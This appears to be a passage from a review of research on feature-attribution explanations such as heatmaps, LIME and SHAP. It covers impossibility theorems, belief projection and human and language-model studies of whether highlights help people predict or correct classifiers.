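Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people in the high cluster. The 85% group still had some high scorers, but the 70% and 55% groups had none. This suggests that people either found the rule or did not, rather than all doing slightly worse as the heatmaps became less correct. Those who found it seem to have done so early. With fully correct heatmaps, average accuracy during practice was reliably above chance by the seventh curve, while in the other groups it never became clearly better than chance.

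It is unclear why 28 people who saw fully correct heatmaps failed to reach a high score. The researchers asked everyone to describe the pattern the AI used, and two coders compared the answers with the true rule. Among those who saw fully correct heatmaps, 31 people named a different pattern, such as the trend of the curve, its variance or the position of the colours, and six named no pattern. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and no feature of the curve, saying, for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas". The display format may have been the obstacle for these people, since they could base their predictions only on the location.

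Naming the right pattern was only partly associated with predicting well. With fully correct heatmaps, 12 of the 14 people who named the pattern were high scorers. Of the 11 high scorers who did not name it, 9 described a wrong pattern and 2 described none. At 85% correctness, 17 people named the pattern, but only 8 of them made at least 16 correct predictions. Baer and colleagues note that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct even if the person understood little. Shifted highlights may also have made the rule harder to apply for people who knew it.

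People's ratings of the explanations did not reliably predict which cluster they belonged to. Among people who saw fully correct heatmaps, the correlations between accuracy and five ratings were between .28 and .43. In the other groups, most were near zero. The correlations were also near zero among people who saw fully correct heatmaps but scored below 16.

Every participant saw a heatmap, so the study cannot show whether heatmaps help or how much of the .690 is due to them. People who saw only the curves and the feedback might have scored .500, or they might have worked out part of the rule. The study also cannot show whether the 70% and 55% heatmaps were useless or harmful. They may have carried too little information, or they may have drawn attention away from a peak that people would otherwise have noticed. The comparison between groups does show that a more correct heatmap made success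 more common.

The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so a heatmap that was accurate about the AI was accurate about the task too. This is not always true with a real model.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Participants in that study had 20 curves with feedback to help them work out the rule. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied how much anyone can infer from the scores for a single input, such as whether a loan applicant's chances would improve if their income rose a little.

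Their theorems cover attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up as SHAP's do, to the output minus the average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and integrated gradients has them under mild conditions on the model. LIME and plain gradients do not have both.

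The theorems also assume that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values further away. They also assume that the model could be any member of a class rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

An invented example shows why the scores fail. Two models use only income to estimate an applicant's chance of getting a loan. The applicant earns 50,000. In the baseline, half the people earn 20,000 and half earn 80,000. The outputs follow straight lines between the incomes in the table.

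| Income | Output of the rising model | Output of the falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 45,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 55,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 80,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both models have an average output of 0.3 across the baseline, so completeness requires a score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for income in both. Earning 5,000 more raises the applicant's chance to 0.6 in the rising model but lowers it to 0.4 in the falling one, so a positive score does not mean that more of the feature raises the output.

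Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, for any two local behaviours a user wants to tell apart, the model class contains two models, one with each behaviour, that give the feature the same score. This is possible because changing a model far from the input can shift its average output enough to give the feature any score, without changing how the model behaves near the input.

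Suppose a user has some method for deciding from the score whether the model rises or falls. It must treat both members of such a pair alike. If it answers "rising" with probability $p$, it is right about the rising model with probability $p$ and right about the falling model with probability $1-p$. Written with worst-case success rates for the two kinds of model, the theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

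and a user who ignores the score and flips a coin does just as well. The same argument applies to asking whether the model depends on a feature at all, so a score of zero does not show that the feature is irrelevant.

This proof does not directly cover features that record only whether a word is present or absent, because they cannot vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for discrete features with more than a few values. Models A and B are a simpler counterexample for words, and it also applies to LIME, which the theorems do not cover.

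The theorem is about the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. For a simple family of curves, with particular choices of input and baseline, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong local direction at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether scores could reveal the direction of a feature's effect and whether the model was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image result is less relevant to heatmaps as people use them, because the test examined single pixels and viewers look at whole regions.

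### Simple models and repeated queries

The proofs don't apply if the model is simple enough. For a linear model, every method that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recovers how the output changes with each feature. Even in a complex model, plain gradients show how the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even for these small changes because they depend on the model's behaviour far from that input.

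How much a reader learns from a score thus depends on what they already know about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this precise. They start with all models the reader considers possible and keep those that give the observed output. Then they keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less complex, measured by how well its members can fit random labels.

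A reader who knows that the model is linear can identify it exactly from its output and gradient at one input. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient rules out some functions, but the remaining set is as complex as before. SHAP is informative if the reader knows that the model is a shallow decision tree, but not if it could be any decision tree. Günther and colleagues conclude that developers should disclose how simple or stable a model is, or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around the input.

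Lay users usually have no such background knowledge. Someone who knows that a model looks for a single word can infer model A from one highlighted "Chicago", but without any knowledge of the model they cannot exclude model B, or a model that also checks the review's length. Günther and colleagues' results are about one explanation of one input, however, and people who see several different cases have more evidence about the rule.

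Another way out is to query the model directly. To find out whether it responds to a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues change the feature by random amounts and check whether the output ever changes by more than some amount $\varepsilon$. This never raises a false alarm. If the feature can change by up to $\delta$ and the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, $n$ queries detect a real dependence with probability

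$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

No lay user will run 20,000 queries, but one query is enough to tell model A from model B. The user adds a street name to a review that names the city and checks the label. It is hard to know what to add, though, because highlights on reviews without a street don't show it.

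## How readers fill the gap with their own reasoning

Most people who see a highlighted review will form an expectation of what the model will do next without testing it by adding a street name. Because the colours do not show the model's rule, readers tend to supply one from their own judgement. The workers who rated emotional words as more important than mild ones in the same shade were probably doing this to a small extent.

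Belief projection means expecting a model to decide as you would. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, used this idea to build a formula that predicts how people will interpret a heatmap. In their theory, people who see no explanation expect the model to choose the label they would choose. When they see a heatmap, they compare it with the one they would have drawn for each label and lean towards thinking the model chose the label that matches best.

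### A formula for reading a heatmap

The formula is Bayes' rule, with $x$ for the image, $e$ for the heatmap and $c$ for a label:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The left side is how strongly the reader believes, after seeing the heatmap, that the model chose label $c$. $P(c \mid x)$ is the same belief before seeing the heatmap, and projection shapes this belief. The term $p(e \mid c, x)$ is how likely the reader would be to give this heatmap as their own reason for choosing $c$. The denominator adds up the product of these two terms for every available label, so that the beliefs sum to 1.

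Yang and colleagues calculate the middle term from the similarity between the heatmap and $e^P_c$, the map that people would draw for label $c$:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}(e, e^P_c))\big], \qquad \text{sim}(e, e^P_c) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

Here $i$ runs over the pixels. The similarity is 1 if both maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly a mismatch counts against a label. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

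Suppose a photograph shows a cat lying on a keyboard, and the model has labelled it either "cat" or "keyboard". With four patches instead of thousands of pixels, the maps might look like this (all numbers are invented):

| | Cat's head | Cat's body | Keyboard | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's map for "cat" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reader's map for "keyboard" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model's heatmap | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

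The heatmap has a similarity of 0.316 to the reader's map for "cat" and 0.894 to the one for "keyboard". Before seeing the heatmap, the reader gave "keyboard" a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25. With only two labels, the formula multiplies these odds by $\exp[\lambda(0.894 - 0.316)]$. For $\lambda = 4$ this factor is 10.1, so the new odds are 2.53 and the reader gives "keyboard" a 72% chance.

If the model did answer "keyboard", the heatmap has led the reader to the right answer. But if the model answered "cat" because many cats in its training photographs were lying on keyboards, the heatmap could look the same, and it would mislead the reader even though it is correct. The formula does not include the model's real reason, because readers judge the heatmap only by the reasons they would have had themselves.

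### Testing the formula on 89 photographs

Yang and colleagues tested the formula with ResNet-50, which had labelled 30 of their 89 photographs correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants saw the true label and a wrong one and predicted which the AI had chosen. When the AI had made a mistake, the wrong label was its actual answer. Forty-one people did this without heatmaps and 46 with them. To make the human maps, 65 other participants marked the regions of the photographs that mattered for the true labels, and another 72 marked those that mattered for the wrong labels.

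Without heatmaps, people predicted the true label in 73% of trials, although the AI had chosen it for only 34% of the photographs. The coefficients of the researchers' regression give these average rates of correct prediction:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% |
| AI was right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% |

Heatmaps helped people recognise some of the AI's mistakes, but people who saw them still missed more than half. People's predictions of the AI improved by an average of 8 percentage points across all 89 photographs, but were worse with the heatmap for 33 of them.

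The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of .86 with people's answers across the photographs. This is partly due to the prior belief, for which Yang and colleagues used the average answers of the group without heatmaps. The comparison of maps also improved the predictions, since a version of the formula with only the prior fitted significantly worse. So did versions with a cruder measure of similarity or without the steady fall-off that Shepard described.

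However, the human maps for the wrong labels are partly guesses about the AI rather than people's own reasons, because people were told to mark what they believed "the robot attended to".

The 73% figure is also weaker evidence of projection than it looks. Yang and colleagues compared participants' predictions with the true labels, which people find easy to recognise, and not with each participant's own answer. Participants may simply have thought that AI is usually right. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimate how well AI agents perform relative to themselves, whereas someone who only projected would expect the AI to do just as well as they do. People also expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

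Decisions without a right answer separate the two explanations better. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make nine choices about money and then predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose for a user. When they could give some of 100 tokens to a stranger, people gave 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. When they could bet some of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling the stake, people bet 32 on average and predicted 36, while GPT-4o bet 12. In all nine problems, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's.

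People's predictions also correlated highly with their own choices. A general belief that AI is capable would not easily produce this pattern, since it does not imply any particular level of generosity. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI projected less. In a second experiment, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices and projected about as strongly. Newer models may choose differently from GPT-4o, but the link between a person's own choice and their prediction does not depend on what the model chooses. The study supports the prior in Yang and colleagues' formula, but it does not test the comparison of maps because participants saw no explanations.

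### Models that emulate people and models that discover patterns

Projection does more or less harm depending on where the correct labels come from. Lai and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a model. In the emulating mode, the labels come from human judgement. For example, people label photographs of objects, and the model learns to label them the same way. In the discovering mode, the labels come from events, such as whether a defendant on bail commits a crime or whether the writer of a review really stayed at the hotel. The model may then find patterns that people do not know or that seem wrong to them. The two modes are ends of a continuum, since a model that emulates experts can still show a novice something new.

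A short calculation shows why this matters for projection. Suppose there are two labels, a person is right with probability $h$, the model is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent. A person who expects the model to agree with them then predicts its output correctly with probability

$$hm + (1-h)(1-m)$$

In an emulation task with $h = 0.95$ and $m = 0.9$, the probability of predicting the model's answer is 0.86, so projection works well without any explanation. If the person can only guess the truth, and many people do little better than that with deceptive reviews, $h$ is 0.5 and the probability is 0.5 however accurate the model is. Even in the emulation task, the person predicts only 5% of the model's mistakes, the cases that matter most, because they have to make the same mistake to predict it.

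Heatmaps and highlights are also harder to use in the discovering mode, because readers may have no idea, or the wrong idea, of what the highlights for "deceptive" should look like. For example, a reader might think that real guests name places and that liars gush. If "Chicago" is highlighted without any sign of which label it supports, this reader would take it as evidence of a genuine review and predict "genuine", although Lai and colleagues' classifier would count the word towards "deceptive". This example applies Yang and colleagues' theory to text, where they have not tested it.

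Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 engineering graduate students, 12 of whom had studied example reviews with highlighted words. All 12 made up their own reasons why those words mattered, to make them easier to remember. Participants also came up with rules that were not in the tutorial. One used the length of the review, on the theory that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines.

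### What an explanation cannot supply

Readers' own ideas can mislead them, but Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that a reader without any intuitions about the task could not use an explanation to catch the model's errors. They distinguish three things a person may understand: the task boundary, which gives the true label for each input; the model boundary, which gives the model's label; and model error, which is where the two differ. Forward simulation measures understanding of the model boundary, and task accuracy measures understanding of the task boundary.

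Their example is an alien who cannot read any human language and has to sort texts by topic with a model's help. If the software highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that this string of symbols makes the model answer "sports". But the alien doesn't know what the string means, so it cannot tell whether the text is about sport or the model has made a mistake.

Chen, Feng and colleagues state this as two theorems about explanations computed from the model alone, which include LIME, SHAP and gradients:

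1. If the reader does not see the model's label, the explanation can improve their understanding of the model boundary.
2. If the reader does see the label, the explanation cannot improve their understanding of the task boundary or of model error any further, unless they have intuitions about the task.

The proof of the second theorem relies on the fact that software calculates the explanation from the model and the input, so the explanation contains no information about the true label that the model lacks. Chen, Feng and colleagues also assume that the model's label is the best guess the model can provide. A reader who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than copy that label. In a discovery task, then, a person and a model together can outperform both the person alone and the model alone only if the person contributes some knowledge. In a pure emulation task, the person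 already knows the right answer and sees any mistake as soon as they see the label.

The second theorem may be too strong about model error. In the miniature hotel classifier, nearly equal amounts of red and green mean that the sum is close to zero, where classifiers tend to be less reliable. A reader who knew this could pick out doubtful predictions without knowing anything about hotels. But they would be relying on an intuition about models, and would still do best to accept each label unless it was more likely wrong than right.

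### Agreement with and without intuitions

To see what happens when people can't rely on their intuitions, Chen, Feng and colleagues asked 242 online participants to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant saw eight profiles showing the person's education and age, a simulated AI's prediction, and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered more to the prediction. The people described were either in their twenties with a master's degree or in their late forties with only a middle school education. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the names "education" and "age" with "feature A" and "feature B".

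People who saw anonymous features agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% of the time for people who knew what the features were. Half of the predictions contradicted the common belief that education matters more than age, so much of this gap must come from people rejecting predictions that looked wrong to them.

Among the 136 people who saw the real names, 70 believed that education matters more and that income rises with both features. Their agreement depended on the prediction and the highlight as follows:

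| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High income for the master's degree, low for middle school | Education | 90.7% |
| The same | Age | 83.6% |
| Low income for the master's degree, high for middle school | Age | 25.0% |
| The same | Education | 22.1% |

The first two rows have identical predictions, so they isolate the effect of the highlight. A highlight that fitted people's beliefs raised agreement by 7 points, a significant difference. Changing the prediction shifted agreement by almost 60 points or more. People thus judged the AI mainly by whether they liked its answer and only slightly by the reason. The profiles were artificial and had no true incomes, so the experiment cannot show whether intuitions made anyone more accurate. Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly validate their theorems.

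### Recognising a cue that should not count

The intuitions that lead to projection can also help readers spot a faulty model. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two kinds of intuition. Readers can use intuitions about relevance to recognize that a feature should not count at all, such as race in a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. They can use intuitions about mechanism to recognize that a feature counts in the wrong direction, for example if a model treats more education as a sign that someone will reoffend.

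People do use such intuitions when they work with a model. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while judging incomes or guessing professions from short biographies. The participants saw predictions from random forests, which combine many decision trees, with LIME scores shown as bars or highlighted words. They overrode predictions when they felt sure of a different answer, disagreed with the features behind the prediction, or saw signs that the AI was unreliable. Some discounted predictions that gave a lot of weight to gender because they knew that models can be biased. Most of the 26 had experience with machine learning, and it was mainly these people who discounted such predictions, so lay users may be less likely to notice possible bias.

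Participants often followed the AI even when they noticed a problem with its explanation. In 17 cases, a participant had identified a profession correctly alone and then saw a wrong prediction with highlighted words. In 10 of these, the participant switched to the wrong answer, including 4 in which they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless. Participants also found reasons to excuse the model. One saw the prediction "professor" with medical words highlighted, decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted it. In a few cases, participants made the opposite mistake and abandoned a correct answer that matched the AI's, mostly because they disagreed with some detail of the explanation.

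It can be hard to tell a bad cue from a discovery. Chen, Feng and colleagues use the word "Chicago" as an example of both. They describe it in one passage as a cue that people rightly recognise as irrelevant to deception, and in another as a counterintuitive pattern from which people could learn that invented reviews lack specific details. Both descriptions can be right, because the word helps identify invented reviews of Chicago hotels but may be misleading elsewhere. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" could be a specific comparison by a real guest. A reader who knows why the word counts could correct the model there, but the highlight does not explain this.

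## Whether highlights help people predict models and make decisions

Highlights could do more good than harm even though readers misjudge shades, cannot infer a model's rule from them and fill the gap with their own reasoning. Researchers test this by comparing people who see highlights with people who do not. Most of these comparisons have found a small benefit or none, and in some designs people can score well just by working out the answer from the colours.

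### Colours that give away the answer

Someone who knows nothing about the miniature classifier can see more red than green in the signed highlights on "Very happy on my trip to Chicago" and answer "deceptive". This is correct, because the red weights add up to 1.7 and the green ones to 1.0. Comparing the colours works on every review in which the coloured words decide the sum, so this person would seem to understand the classifier very well in a forward-simulation test. Without the colours they could only guess, because they have not learnt which words count.

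Other displays also reveal the model's output. Hase and Bansal point out that a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, which usually gives the output away. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Treviso and Martins in which people tried to predict a model's output from the explanation alone. Explanations based on attention weights and on deleting words were useful for this.

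Leakage also raises task accuracy whenever the model is better at the task than the person. Arora and colleagues trained a linear classifier that labelled 87.8% of hotel reviews correctly, while people manage about 60%. If signed highlights always reveal the classifier's label, and people answer half of the reviews by comparing the colours and use their own judgment on the rest, their expected accuracy is 0.5 × 87.8 + 0.5 × 60, or about 74%. They gain 14 points without learning anything about hotels or the classifier, and would gain as much if they were shown the classifier's label and followed it half the time.

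The simplest safeguard is to show highlights only on practice cases, then test people on new cases without them. Hase and Bansal did this in their forward test, and note that three earlier studies had used the same cases for explaining and testing. But testing without highlights partly tests memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learnt from 16 explained cases. Arora and colleagues therefore gave people one test review after every two practice reviews. Testing without highlights also differs from ordinary use, where people see highlights on the case they have to judge.

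In counterfactual simulation, people see the explanation while they predict the model's output for an edited input, so the colours do not directly reveal the answer. Researchers have to balance the edits, or people could do well by always answering that the output stays the same. Hase and Bansal chose edits that left the output unchanged half the time.

In a study of decisions, the important comparison is between people who see the model's label with highlights and people who see the label alone. If highlights add nothing to the label, the first group should do no better than the second.

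### Predicting the output for new cases

With these safeguards in place, Hase and Bansal found little benefit. They tested five kinds of explanation on small neural networks that classified film reviews or census records, in 39 sessions with 32 undergraduates. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of outputs for reviews and 71% for records. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the records (95% interval ±8.8) and by 1.0 point on the reviews (±9.6). These figures combine forward and counterfactual simulation.

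The difference between records and reviews may come from how often features recur. Every census record has the same columns, so a student who learns from one record how education counts can apply this to the next, whereas most of the words in a film review do not appear in the next one. LIME also failed on some reviews because no single word mattered much. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but rated the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. LIME had given each of its five words a weight below 0.04 and put almost all the weight, 0.91, into the baseline, so its explanation did not indicate that these edits would change the output. Only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after people had seen explanations of various kinds.

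The students saw LIME's scores as a list of words or columns with numbers, so the misreadings of shade that Schuff and colleagues found cannot explain the poor result for text. Small samples might explain it, since some combinations of method and data had only three complete sessions, and the interval for LIME on text is consistent with a gain of 10 points. The positive result is also less secure than its p value of .014 suggests, because Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, at least one p value that small would still occur about 13% of the time.

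One method in the study explained by example. It classified each new case by its similarity to stored cases, called prototypes, and showed people the closest one. Seeing the prototype improved accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (p = .032). Accuracy in forward simulation fell by 2.6 points, a change well within chance. Hase and Bansal suggest that such explanations may help only when people have them next to the case in question.

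Arora and colleagues summarise two other human studies that also found limits. In one, heatmaps shown during both practice and the test did not help people predict the answers of a model that answers questions about images. In the other, people could simulate a linear model of property prices when it had two features but not when it had eight. So a person can see every weight in a model and still fail to predict its output because there are too many to combine.

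### Editing a review to change the output

People who cannot predict a model's output might still know how to influence it. Arora and colleagues tested this with 173 American Mechanical Turk workers, using the same collection of hotel reviews as Lai and colleagues. Each participant worked with either a linear classifier or BERT.

In the practice phase, workers read a review, guessed the model's label and then saw the label, the model's confidence in it and, in some groups, highlights. They then had three minutes to edit the review to try to lower the model's confidence or change its label. The output and highlights updated as they typed. They could turn "My husband and I" into "We", for example, but could not change what the review said about the stay. The test phase was the same but without highlights. Workers saw 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. Counting their edits, they saw the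 model's output for about 225 different texts.

The percentages below are averages for each group of about 25 workers. The last column gives the average fall in the model's confidence, in percentage points.

| Model | Highlights in practice | Labels predicted | Labels flipped in practice | Labels flipped in test | Fall in confidence in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
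| Linear | The model's own weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| BERT | Weights of a linear imitation | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| BERT | The same, plus lists of words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

No kind of highlight significantly improved people's predictions. Even highlights showing the linear classifier's exact weights did not, although that model is the simplest to explain and the only one whose highlights are certain to be correct.

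Among people who worked on the linear classifier, those who could see highlights flipped more than four times as many labels as those who could not. They could change the red words without remembering them, and most of their advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed. Arora and colleagues call the remaining gain of about 3 points in confidence significant, but the interval in their results runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

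LIME's highlights did not help people with BERT even during practice, although people paid attention to them. The first word people replaced was among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review 67% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random edits. But changing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than changing the words highlighted by integrated gradients.

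For the linear imitation in the last two rows, Arora and colleagues had BERT label 13,700 more hotel reviews and trained a linear classifier to reproduce those labels, which it did for 88.2% of the reviews. The classifier's weights are the same for every review, whereas LIME computes new scores for each one. One group saw these weights as highlights, together with the 20 strongest words for each class. In the test, this group flipped 31.6% of BERT's labels, compared with 12.4% for the group without highlights, a clearly significant difference. About one in five of their edits added or removed a listed word. No group saw the lists alone, so the experiment does not show how much the highlights contributed.

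Yet the group with the lists predicted BERT's labels no better than the others. Predicting a label requires weighing all the evidence in a review, whereas changing it requires knowing only a few words that influence it. Someone who knows only that "Chicago" counts towards "deceptive" in the miniature classifier can delete the word to lower the sum, but has no basis for predicting the label of a review that does not mention the city.

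### Making decisions with a model's help

Highlights can also help people reach the right answer themselves. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different amounts of help from a classifier. Explanations without the classifier's label improved accuracy slightly, while showing the label improved it by more than 20% in relative terms. When people had the label, adding an explanation led to about the same accuracy as telling them that the classifier performed well.

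This suggests that the highlights worked mainly by leading people to accept the model's label. Accepting the label raises accuracy on a task where the model does far better than people, even if nobody understands why the highlighted words matter, but it would do harm where the model is often wrong.

Results differ for photographs, which people recognise easily. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Metrics*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users and 11 experts to judge whether an image classifier's labels were right. Heatmaps were no more effective than showing the training images closest to the photograph. When telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. Computed measures of heatmap quality also did not predict well how people performed with the heatmaps.

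Chen, Liao and colleagues, whose participants thought aloud about incomes and professions, also compared how accurately people made decisions when shown attribution scores or similar cases. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) report in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* that only the similar cases improved performance. For incomes, people given the model's advice with attribution scores were less accurate on average than people given no advice.

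People can check a prediction against similar training examples. If the classifier calls a dog a husky but the nearest training images are all malamutes, a person can see that something is wrong without knowing how the classifier works. A heatmap over the dog's face would not reveal this, because it is consistent with either breed.

### Language models and their own explanations

The models in these studies assign one of a few labels. A language model that generates free-form answers can also generate written explanations of them, which may or may not be more useful than attribution scores.

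In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a language model, GPT-5-mini, made the predictions instead of people. Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. When they put attribution scores into a fixed sentence pattern, the gain was close to zero for the most influential word and 10 to 17 percentage points for the most influential sentence. When GPT-4o-mini turned the scores into more fluent prose, the gain was about 2 points. Explanations that a model wrote after giving its answer added 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer added 18 to 24.

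Much of that last gain does not depend on which model produced the reasoning. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2. The reasoning apparently gave GPT-5-mini more information about the passage than about Llama. In one published example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage does not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the new question is when this office was founded. The reasoning therefore nearly reveals the answer, as signed colours do for a classifier.

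Highlights could also keep some of the context that single words lack. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes highlights that link words instead of scoring them separately. Linking a name in a claim to the same name in the evidence for it, for example, could show a connection that colouring the two words separately does not.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth tested whether a model's own explanations help people predict its answers. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or by about 15 correct predictions in 700. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of this difference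 would be about 2.6 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though part of this may come from seeing the same question a second time. But explanations also made some people confident in wrong predictions. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth list this as a case where a persuasive detail led people away from a correct prediction.

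Accuracy also depended on the type of follow-up question. When the follow-up added background facts to the original question, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When it reversed an assumption, for example by giving France a president instead of a king and asking whether he would go to Berlin, people started at 36%, worse than guessing, and reached only 40%. An explanation of the original answer often left out the condition that had changed.

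The two language models gained far more than the people did, about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. Some of this gain may have come from guessing more often. The models could decline to make a prediction, and declining seems to have counted as an error, because the weaker model started at 40.5% on some of these yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the items that people also answered, the models' predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations.

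### Models in place of human participants

Language models are much cheaper than human participants, so researchers increasingly use them to rank explanation methods. But the models may solve the task themselves and ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four language models of up to 15 billion parameters, running without step-by-step reasoning. The models predicted the labels that text classifiers had given to film reviews, biographies, news and other short texts, again with no human participants.

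The classifiers were wrong on half of the texts. A predictor that always gave the true label would therefore score 50%. But on several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes, and had seen neither explanations nor any of the classifier's outputs. If $e$ is the share of the classifier's errors that a predictor reproduces, its score can be at most

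$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times e$$

so a score of 70% requires $e$ to be at least 40%. The predictors were making many of the classifiers' mistakes on their own, presumably because the same texts confuse both.

Explanations could add little because so much was already predictable. LIME scores gave one predictor, Qwen-3.5-9B, a small but significant gain. Two other predictors showed the same pattern, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse. The content of an explanation also mattered surprisingly little. For one set of biographies, a method that described the class "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" scored exactly as well as one that used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Telling the predictor to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

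These models predicted that the classifier would answer as they would, as people do in belief projection. Explanations helped most clearly when the predictors had trouble with the task itself, such as telling anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues add that these results don't prove the predictors ignored the explanations.

Replacing the class names with "Class_1" and "Class_2", so that the predictor has to learn what they mean, removes one shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately useless explanation that gave only the real name of the class the classifier had chosen. It outscored every genuine explanation of its type because it revealed what "Class_1" stood for. They recommend including such a baseline in any test of this kind, along with more of the classifier's errors and tasks that the predictor cannot easily solve alone.

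Kenny and colleagues asked only whether models rank explanation methods in the same order as people do, even if the scores differ. They gave 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, adapted versions of five earlier human studies. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

One of the five was the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues. In the income task, all 14 models ordered the three conditions (similar cases, no advice and attribution scores) in a way that correlated positively with the human order. This is limited evidence, because half of all possible orders of three conditions would do so. Four models reproduced the human order exactly, and nine had a correlation of 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring conditions. In the profession task, where the input is text, the models were so accurate without help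 that explanations could make little difference, and Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main analysis.

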